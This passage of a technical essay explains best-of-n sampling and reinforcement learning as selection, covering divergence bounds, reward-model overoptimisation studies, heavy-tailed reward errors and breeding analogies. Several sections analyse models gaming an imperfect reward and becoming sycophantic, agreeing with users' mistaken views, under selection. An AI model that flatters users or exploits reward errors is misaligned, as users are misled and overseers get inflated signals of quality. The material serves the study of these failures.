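| Total variation | (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)) | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Rényi, order 2 | log[n² / (2n − 1)] | 1.66 | 6.22 |
| KL(p‖q), with the base first | n − 1 − log n | 6.70 | 992 |

Chi-squared is the variance of the weights across the base model's outputs. Total variation is the share of probability that selection moves from some outputs to others, which is up to 70% for best-of-10. Rényi divergences have an adjustable order α, and their bound is log[n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)] / (α − 1). This bound approaches the KL formula as α approaches 1. As α increases, the largest weights count for more and the bound rises towards log n.

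If a threshold keeps a fraction a of the base model's outputs, every Rényi divergence of the selected distribution q from the base distribution p equals −log a, because selection multiplies the probability of each kept output by the same factor, 1/a. The reverse divergence, KL(p‖q), is infinite because the threshold gives zero probability to outputs that the base model produces. Best-of-n makes low-scoring outputs rare but still possible, so its KL(p‖q) is finite.

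### How many draws a given divergence needs

Rearranging the formulas shows that reaching a given KL divergence takes e^KL draws on average with a threshold and about e^(KL+1) draws, or 2.7 times as many, with best-of-n when n is large. Best-of-n therefore takes about 400 draws to reach 5 nats, 60,000 to reach 10 nats, and 1.3 billion to reach 20 nats.

The 10-nat figure comes from the OpenAI post, which reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. To reach that divergence, best-of-n would have to generate 60,000 summaries for every one returned, so the post describes it as suitable only for small amounts of optimisation.

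Any method of choosing among complete outputs needs a number of draws that grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence. If a method uses m draws on average, no weight can exceed m, as the previous section showed, so the divergence is at most log m. Threshold rejection has a divergence of exactly log m.

The same sample requirement appears in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting draws from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that roughly e^KL draws are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate in a fairly general setting. Accurately estimating an average under a distribution 10 nats from the base model therefore takes tens of thousands of the base model's outputs.

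Selecting while the text is still being written gets around the limit, because the base model never draws the final output as a whole. In blockwise best-of-n, the program draws n candidates for the next few tokens, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is at most the best-of-n formula times the average number of blocks. With 16 candidates for each of five blocks, this bound is 9.2 nats, though the program generates only as much text as 16 complete outputs. The method is closer to breeding over several generations than to one round of selection, and it requires a reward that can score unfinished text.

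Soft best-of-n can draw many candidates without moving far from the base model. It picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/β), instead of always taking the highest scorer. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model never exceeds that of the exponential tilt with the same β, however large n is.

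Phan and colleagues also give an estimate that can be computed from the rewards alone, log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. Its average is at least the divergence of soft best-of-n and exceeds that of the tilt by less than log 2. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an earlier bound that depends only on n, β and the range of the reward, so it doesn't change with how common high-reward outputs already are. In a model with eight outputs, Phan and colleagues found that the tilt's divergence was much larger when those outputs were rare than when they were common. The newer estimate doesn't help with ordinary best-of-n, where the winner has selection probability 1, so the entropy is zero and the estimate is just log n.

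### What the divergence leaves out

The OpenAI post describes KL divergence as a measure of how much optimisation has been done, which is accurate as long as "optimisation" doesn't imply improvement. Suppose the reward is an arbitrary number computed from the output's characters, different for every output. Best-of-16 would still diverge from the base model by 1.84 nats, provided no single output is too likely, but the answers would be no better. Similarly, selection intensity measures how strictly a breeder selects, not whether the trait is worth having.

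KL divergence is also insensitive to large changes in rare outputs. Imagine that training raises the probability of one harmful output from one in a trillion to one in a hundred, and scales everything else down slightly to make room. The divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats

which is only a little more than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains the difference: KL averages the logarithms of the weights, which dampens the effect of rare, very large ones. Best-of-2 could never cause such a change, because it can at most double an output's probability. A cap on the weights is thus a stronger guarantee than a small divergence, and best-of-n provides one automatically.

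The KL divergence also doesn't show which features of the text have changed. Gui and colleagues warn that models with the same KL divergence can behave very differently. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and summarisation with several methods, including their own, which imitates best-of-n, and DPO and IPO, which train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In some cases, the DPO and IPO models that won about as often as the model trained with their method nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences.

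Part of the trouble may be that the KL divergence between distributions over long texts is hard to estimate from a limited sample. Training against an inaccurate estimate makes this worse, because the model can learn to exploit the errors. Best-of-n avoids both problems because its divergence has a known upper bound and it never optimises against an estimate. But it can still make answers longer if the reward model scores long answers higher, and the only way to find out is to measure their length.

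## What selecting on a reward does to true quality and other traits

Best-of-n selects on the reward, so true quality changes only to the extent that it correlates with the reward. Similarly, a trait that a breeder cares about but can't measure changes only to the extent that it correlates with the trait the breeder does measure. An answer's length, tone and readiness to agree with the user also change only as far as they correlate with the reward.

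### The change in any trait is a covariance

Let z(y) be a property of output y that can be written as a number and belongs to the text itself, such as its word count, or 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The selection differential is the covariance between weight and reward, and the same algebra gives the change in z:

change in the mean of z = Σ p·w·z − Σ p·z = Cov(w, z)

This is the selection term of the Price equation, applied to any trait, not just the reward. The transmission term is again zero.

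For best-of-n, the weights depend only on n and on how an output ranks, so a developer can use the identity to forecast the mean of z. This requires one batch of N outputs, each with a reward and a value of z. The output ranked i-th from the bottom by reward is the best in a fraction C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n) of all the ways to pick n of the N, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four outputs and n = 2, the fractions are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 from worst to best. Averaging z with these weights estimates its mean under best-of-2, and the same four outputs can be reused for n = 3 and n = 4. WebGPT's developers introduced this estimator, and most measurements of best-of-n at large n rely on it.

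### Where heritability comes back in

Suppose that among outputs with reward r, the average true quality is a straight line, a + b·r. The weights depend only on the reward, so the scatter of quality around the line averages out:

Cov(w, quality) = Cov(w, a + b·r) = b · Cov(w, r) = b · S

This is the breeder's equation, R = h²S, with the slope b in the place of heritability. The resemblance goes further than the form. Heritability is itself a slope, that of an animal's breeding value (the part of its merit that it passes on) against its measured trait, and it equals the additive genetic variance divided by the total. If the reward is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal curves, then

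b = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and show that it also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within a narrow range. They call the shortfall "regressional Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

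With a slope of 0.5, quality and error vary equally. Best-of-16 then raises the reward by 1.77 of its standard deviations. Half of that gain, 0.88, is true quality, and the other half is error. The quality gain is 1.25 standard deviations of quality itself, because quality varies less than the reward, which also includes error. Best-of-1,000 raises the reward by 3.24 of its standard deviations and true quality by 1.62 on the same scale. Half of the reward's gain is still error, but the answers are better than those from best-of-16.

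Like heritability, b depends on the population in which it is measured. If the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 1 and true quality has a standard deviation of 2, b is 0.8. On a prompt where the base model's answers are all about equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in quality, b for the same reward model is 0.2. Only rejection-sampling fine-tuning requires a second slope, for how much of the gain the fine-tuned model retains.

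### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

In the linear case, true quality should keep rising as selection gets stricter. For a normally distributed reward, the gain in reward is close to σ·√(2·KL), so a plot of true quality against d = √KL should be a nearly straight line.

Gao and colleagues tested what happens in practice. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one that this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on nine tenths of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then selected answers with a small reward model and looked up the gold scores of those answers. The answers came from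 GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, in most experiments one with 1.2 billion parameters. Gold scores were scaled to have a variance of 1 and an average of 0 for the starting model.

The reward went on rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 2.25 nats, or about 25 draws, it would be back at the base model's level at 9 nats, or about 22,000 draws. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the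 KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and they doubt that the second holds near the origin, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell off more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, the gold score started higher and gained less from selection, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between reward and gold score was nearly the same. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both for the gold score to peak and for it to decline.

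β would be zero in the linear case, so it measures the departure from linearity. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to "extremal Goodhart", in which selection reaches outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps.

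If true quality falls as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the outputs at the very top of the reward ranking must be worse, on average, than some ranked below them. Let m(u) be the average true quality of outputs at quantile u of the reward. Mean quality under best-of-n is the average of m(u) with density n·u^(n−1), and raising n shifts that density towards higher u. If m never decreased, mean quality could not fall as n grew. A positive slope of true quality on reward that is below 1, or a slope of zero, therefore cannot produce the decline.

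One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a reward of 0.90, up from 0.23, but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner described a pothole and had the highest gold score of all, 0.55. Results for a single prompt are this erratic because each new winner is one particular text, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

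The gold model was itself a neural network with the same architecture as the small reward models. Any gap between its scores and what people want would be in addition to the effects that the experiment measured.

### What the 2026 re-examination found

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the best achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons behind the reward, a relation for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

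√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

The reasoning uses maxima of normal draws, as in the section on selection intensity. Imagine a large stock of possible answers whose qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and suppose that any one prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. A limit of K on the divergence keeps the gain at or below σ·√(2K), whatever the data. The comparisons impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so selection can do no better than to find the best of those 2pM, and its gain is at most

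σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM))

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 4.2 standard deviations, and divergence beyond about 8.7 nats cannot raise it. Doubling it would take about 10¹⁵ relevant answers instead of 6,000. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

Their experiment repeated the 2022 design with larger and newer models. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models were Qwen3 networks with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, formed up to 300,000 comparisons, and evaluated each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each number of comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

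With noise-free labels and the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Replacing best-of-n with the exponential tilt made almost no difference. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold ranking, the √log M curve fit less well, accounting for about 95% to 96% of the variance for the two smaller reward models.

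The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for a logarithm. A curve in log M accounted for 99.0% of the variance in the first case, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest model's peaks slightly better than √log M did. The two curves have nearly the same shape over the range tested, because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger reward models but not for the smallest.

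The experiment measured how the height of the peak depends on data, so it did not test the 2022 formula for the decline. In the theory's proofs, the reward of an answer is its expected quality given all the comparisons. The mean quality of the selected answers then equals their mean reward under any method of selection, so mean quality against mean reward has a slope of exactly 1. As selection becomes stricter, quality can level off but never fall. Having too few comparisons would therefore, by itself, produce only a plateau. A decline requires a reward that overrates some answers relative to the evidence, as networks trained on comparisons evidently do.

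### Errors with heavier tails than quality

The slope formula assumed normal errors. Keep the errors independent of quality but give them another shape, and the straight line bends. If quality is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², an output with reward r has an expected quality of

−σ² · (d/dr) log g(r)

where g is the density of the reward over the base model's outputs. (Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula.) Expected quality is high where the density is falling steeply, in proportion to its height.

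For normal errors, log g falls increasingly steeply, and the formula gives the straight line again. For errors with an exponential tail, log g eventually falls at a constant rate, so expected quality levels off. If g falls only as a power of r, such as r⁻⁴, expected quality is about 4σ²/r, which shrinks towards zero. An output with an extreme reward is then almost certainly an ordinary output with an extreme error.

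The next table shows how this affects best-of-n. In both columns, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have a variance of 3. In the last column, the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density falls as r⁻⁴.

| n | Gain in quality, normal errors | Gain in quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
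| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 |

With heavy-tailed errors, selecting from a thousand draws improves true quality about as much as selecting from two. A developer who measured only up to n = 10 would see nothing wrong. The slope estimated from ordinary outputs wouldn't show the problem either, because it would be 0.25 in both columns.

Heavy tails thus give a second explanation for a peak, but only for a decline towards the base model's level. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, likewise explains that unboundedly bad outcomes cannot occur under its assumption that error and quality are independent. The post assumes independence because others had already studied conflicting goals, and it aims to show that optimisation can fail without any conflict. The best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues falls below the starting level if it is extended far enough,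 which requires high errors to go together with low quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the question to RLHF with a KL penalty. If the reward is quality plus an independent error, the exponential tilt's weight exp(reward/β) is exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β), so the tilt acts on each part separately. If quality is normally distributed with variance σ², its mean then rises by σ²/β, however large the errors, and a weaker penalty always helps. This result requires the average of exp(error/β) to be finite. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, that average is infinite and the optimum doesn't exist.

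In the heavy-tailed case, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more true quality than the base model. Their KL divergence can be as small as one likes, so the penalty does nothing to rule them out. Suppose that errors above t points occur with probability 1/t², so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that returns such outputs once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the mean error by at least 100 points. Its divergence is

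0.0001 · log(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻¹²) + 0.9999 · log 0.9999 ≈ 0.0017 nats

and quality barely moves, because 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are as they were. Do the same with a normal error, and the price in nats grows with the size of the error instead of vanishing.

Best-of-n, whose weights never exceed n, would need 100 million draws to reach such a policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive bounds from this kind of observation in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They consider rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ). The tail is like a normal distribution's when θ = 2, exponential when θ = 1, and heavy when θ < 1. Under best-of-n, the mean reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem.

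An example from Zhang and colleagues shows that limiting KL divergence does not necessarily limit the mean reward. A program returns the best of n outputs with probability c/log n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the information its choice carries about the rewards stays bounded, but for θ = 1/2 the mean reward grows at least in proportion to log n. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the Rényi divergence, which counts large weights more heavily. Under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, the best policy gives no weight to outputs with reward r below some threshold t and weight proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α−1)) to those above it. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero, so the weights above t become equal and the policy approaches threshold rejection.

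These bounds apply only to the reward, and a bounded reward can still be mostly error. With θ = 1/2 and independent errors, the expected quality at reward r falls off as 1/√r for large r, so strict best-of-n again returns answers little better than the base model's. Capping the weights limits how far selection can go wrong but doesn't make the selected outputs good.

It is unclear how much of this applies to current reward models. Zhang and colleagues observe that common open-source reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to build heavy tails into the reward for one set of experiments. A model that writes answers of limited length also has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards have a maximum, and the theorem about infinite reward can hold only approximately, over the range of rewards that selection reaches. Developers should also be able to find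 an error large enough to dominate an average by checking a log of rewards.

Independence is less likely to hold than light tails. A reward model's errors come from features of the text, such as length or a confident tone, and there is little reason to expect these features to be unrelated to quality. When independence fails, light tails don't prevent m(u) from turning downwards, because even a bounded error can cause this if it is largest on bad answers. The guarantee in *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore requires errors that are both light-tailed and independent, and the paper warns that conditions that intuitively seem sufficient often are not.

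### Traits that nobody selected for

Breeders call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. For model outputs, the covariance identity implies that selection moves a trait by ρ·i of its standard deviations if the trait's average at a given reward is linear in the reward, where ρ is the trait's correlation with the reward and i is the selection intensity.

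Suppose that answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, and that length has a correlation of 0.3 with the score from a preference model, a reward model trained on human choices. Best-of-16 returns answers that are 0.3 × 1.77 × 60 ≈ 32 words longer on average, and the extra words may not make them any better. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality, and selection then lengthens answers without improving them. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, they saw optimised models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

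Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, increases in the same way, even if nobody intends to select for it. Suppose 40% of the base model's answers agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and the preference model scores those answers half a standard deviation higher on average. The slope of agreement on reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so best-of-16 raises the share of agreeing answers by 0.12 × 1.77, from 40% to about 61%. At n = 1,000 it is nearly 80%.

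Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the same mathematics to reinforcement learning. They take w over a single training update and derive the Price equation for the change in any trait. They call a trait a "hitchhiker" if the updates amplify or suppress it even though the reward does not target it. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of outputs that show an unwanted hitchhiker. In the sycophancy example, subtracting half a standard deviation from the score of every agreeing answer would make the two groups' average scores equal and remove the linear response. A developer can do this only for traits they know about and can detect.

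Their first test used a table of probabilities instead of a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality, which determined how often it earned a reward, and a trait that was either present or absent. The researchers varied the correlation between trait and quality, but the reward never depended on the trait. They trained the table with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws a group of outputs per prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative.

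The Price equation matched these curves perfectly because w is calculated from the probabilities after the update, so its covariance with the trait equals the change in the trait by definition. The test is informative about how well a sample of outputs can replace the full table. With 64 or more sampled outputs per update, the final estimate was within 0.0052 of the true change in the trait's frequency, and with fewer it was off by up to 0.024.

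The second test trained a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. In some runs, every prompt contained a hint, such as a user's guess that the answer is B. These hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Other runs had no hints. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

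The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint after training. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were no hints, the measure of following wrong hints ended near zero. In every condition, the estimated covariances summed over all 100 updates came within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over the repeats.

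That agreement shows that a developer can estimate the selection term from a modest number of responses, here 1,024 per update for each version of the hint. Like the first test, this test involves no forecast, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. In best-of-n, unlike in training, the weights are known before any selection.

The pattern across conditions arises because copying the hint beats guessing only if the hints are right more than 25% of the time, which is how often a guess among four options is right. The model was small and had at most 16 tokens for its response, which left hardly any room for working, so copying a fairly reliable hint was a good way to earn the reward. Following hints did produce correct answers during training, whereas floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame. The covariance, which is the same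 in both situations, measures how far a trait spreads. Only an experiment that changes the trait, as the switched hints did, can show what the trait does.

Soubki and colleagues also looked inside a model, where the transmission term need not be zero. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates that activity into components. The same text can activate a feature more or less strongly after an update, much as a calf can differ from its parents. This effect averaged 55% of the size of the total change for the five features with the highest initial correlation with reward, and 2% for the five with the most negative correlation.

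The selection and transmission terms had opposite signs for one feature. In fresh samples from one run, the selection term over the first three updates was +0.097, because the outputs that became more common activated the feature more. The transmission term was −0.143, because the updated model activated the feature less on the same text, so the feature's average level fell despite positive selection. The signs were the same in the other two runs.

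## What the base distribution allows selection to reach

Selection multiplies each output's base probability by a weight, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Selection can therefore return only outputs in the base distribution's support, the set of outputs with probability above zero. The mean reward after selection is an average over those outputs, so it cannot exceed the highest reward among them. This limit applies to best-of-n, threshold rejection, the exponential tilt and every other reweighting.

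### From a literal limit to a practical one

Selection can only return strings that have nonzero probability under the base model, but taken literally, this limit rarely matters. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has some probability at every step, and so does every string that fits within the model's maximum length. If a conjecture has a proof that fits within that length, the proof has nonzero probability, and so do versions of it with errors.

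Many samplers keep only the most likely tokens at each step, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, and give the rest a probability of exactly zero. If a good answer needs a discarded token at any step, no number of draws will produce it.

Otherwise, the limit that matters is the number of draws. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, the first correct answer takes 1/p draws on average. The chance that n draws include at least one correct answer is

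pass@n = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n are wrong. Here p is the total probability of all correct outputs, which can be high even if each particular text is extremely rare.

| Draws | p = 0.3 | p = 0.01 | p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Draws needed for 95% | 9 | 299 | 3.0 million |

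For the question with p = 10⁻⁶, a thousand draws have only about a 0.1% chance of including a correct answer. Such small probabilities are common in long outputs. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, p is about one in a million.

A benchmark's average score doesn't show how much extra draws will help. If the three values of p above are equally common among the questions, the model answers 10.3% of them correctly with one draw and 54.5% with 100. On a benchmark where every question has p = 0.103, one draw gives the same score, but 100 draws solve almost every question. Failures don't reveal much about p either. After 1,000 wrong answers to a question, a developer can be fairly confident that p is below 0.003, but p could be one in 10,000 or one in 10³⁰.

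### Coverage and the choice of n

Theorists describe how well the base distribution supplies good outputs by its coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define it relative to a comparator, a distribution q whose quality the developer would like to match. With w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the coverage coefficient is the average weight over the comparator's outputs:

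C = Σ q(y) · w(y)

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of q from p. A large C means poor coverage, because the comparator relies on outputs that the base model rarely produces. A stricter version, the uniform coverage coefficient C∞, uses the largest weight instead of the average.

If the comparator is the base distribution restricted to correct answers, every correct answer has weight 1/p, so C and C∞ both equal 1/p. In other cases, C∞ can be much larger than C. If the comparator raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise follows the base model, C∞ is 1,000 but C is only about 2.

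Huang and colleagues measure a method by its regret, which is the comparator's mean true quality minus the method's. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward over the base model's outputs. They prove that for any method, however many draws it uses, there are cases where the regret is at least √C · ε/4. Worse coverage, which means a larger C, therefore increases the regret that reward errors can cause.

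For best-of-n, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about

C/n + √n · ε

provided n is somewhat larger than C. The first term shrinks as the sample becomes more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second grows because best-of-n's weights can be as large as n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean size of the error among selected outputs is at most ε times the square root of Σ p·w². That sum is at most n, since no weight exceeds n and the weights average 1.

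With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 100, where each is 0.1. At n = 10,000 the first term is only 0.001, but the second is 1, the whole range of the scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

A simple example shows that best-of-n can do this badly. Suppose the reward is exact except for one worthless answer, which has a base probability of one in 10,000 and a reward of 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01. If no other answer scores as high, best-of-10,000 returns the worthless one 63% of the time.

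Huang and colleagues prove that this growth in regret is unavoidable in some cases with good average coverage. They also prove that for every n there is such a case where best-of-n has regret at least on the order of ε^(2/3), which for small ε is much larger than the ε that the best method achieves. These are worst cases, and a real reward model's errors may do less harm. But the best n depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are seldom known to a developer.

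Under uniform coverage, best-of-n does much better. Once n is at least C∞, the first term becomes exp(−n/C∞). For a question with a right answer, this is approximately (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that every draw is wrong. About C∞ · log(1/ε) draws then bring the regret close to the best possible. For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 46 draws.

For the general case, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which gives outputs zero weight below a reward cut-off and weight proportional to the reward's excess above it. Zhang and colleagues found this shape to be optimal under a limit on the Rényi divergence of order 2. The method estimates the cut-off from a batch of outputs, then uses the accept-reject method from statistics to draw one output according to the weights. A separate setting, β, caps the weights, so extra draws make the sampling more accurate without making selection stricter.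 With β tuned to C and ε, the method's regret is within a constant factor of the best possible, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

### Finding a good output and recognising it

Pass@n is the chance that the sample contains a correct answer. Best-of-n returns that answer only if the reward ranks it first, so

chance of a correct result = pass@n × chance that a correct answer ranks first, given that the sample has one

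The second factor is 1 with a perfect checker, but it can be very small with a reward model that overrates even a few wrong answers. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers are correct, and another 0.1% are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer if the sample has at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ.

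| n | Sample contains a correct answer | Best-of-n returns one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 57.4% |
| 239 | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

Up to about 100 draws, the main obstacle is finding a correct answer. After that, the main obstacle is recognising one, and beyond 239 draws the result gets worse. Mean reward keeps rising towards the same limit, but in this case the outputs with the highest reward are wrong.

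An experiment by Huang and colleagues shows how much depends on recognising good responses. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer questions from GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set. They drew 20,000 responses to each question and sampled from these to simulate best-of-8,192 with four reward models. The figures are changes in accuracy relative to the base model.

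| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

The same model wrote all the answers, so within each column the chance that a sample contained a correct answer was the same, and the differences come from the reward models. With the smallest reward model, selecting from 8,192 GSM8K answers gave worse results than drawing just one. The largest reward model was only second best on MATH.

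InferenceTimePessimism turned the loss of 5.6% into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. It did better than best-of-n on average, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong, so C and C∞ were equal and the theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal. They expect a larger advantage where the quality of the reasoning also counts.

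### How a herd can pass its founders

Breeders can produce animals outside the range of the ones they start with. Suppose a trait depends on 100 genes, each with a favourable variant that half of the animals have. The average animal has 50 favourable variants, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 100 founders has about 62. The chance that a given founder has all 100 is about one in 10³⁰, but the herd as a whole has every variant, and mating can combine them in one animal.

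Suppose two animals, each with 60 favourable variants, have a calf that takes each gene at random from one parent or the other. The parents typically share 36 of their favourable variants, so between them they have 84 different ones. An average calf has 60, like its parents, but the best of 100 calves would have nearly 69. This reshuffling is called recombination, and repeating it for many generations can produce animals that the founding herd would almost never have contained.

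The statistician William Gosset, writing as Student, made the same argument in *Evolution by Selection* (1933) with a population whose trait averages 200. If only the top half mates, the mean rises to 208 while the spread hardly changes, so the breeder can repeat the process until the mean is well beyond the most extreme individual in the original population, "without fresh mutations". Gosset admitted that the example was absurdly simplified, and for evidence he turned to a maize experiment at the University of Illinois. The experiment was still running in 2005. By then, according to *From Means to QTL* (2007), the plants selected for high oil had been through 106 generations without reaching a limit.

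The Virginia chicken lines give a clearer comparison with sampling. The experiment began in 1957 with 15 males and 87 females (Siegel and Honaker, 2025, *Sexual dimorphism for juvenile body weight in chickens*). Breeders have since selected one line for high weight at eight weeks and another for low weight. The founding population averaged 797 grams, with a standard deviation of 120 grams (Sheng, Pettersson and colleagues, 2015, *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation*). After 40 generations, the high line averaged 1,412 grams, which is 5.1 of those standard deviations above the founding average.

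If weights in the founding population followed a normal curve, about one bird in seven million would be that heavy. *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* reports that the breeders chose each generation's parents from about 150 to 250 birds per line, so they needed only about 6,000 to 10,000 birds per line over 40 generations.

New mutations may have contributed, so recombination may not explain the whole gain. Sheng and colleagues crossed the two lines for 15 generations and tested 99 genome regions where the high and low lines had ended up with different variants, both probably inherited from the founders. Sixteen regions were associated with weight. Each had a small effect, but together they accounted for about 44% of the 1,242-gram difference between the lines. Under a stricter statistical test, only eight regions were associated with weight, and they accounted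 for 20% of the difference.

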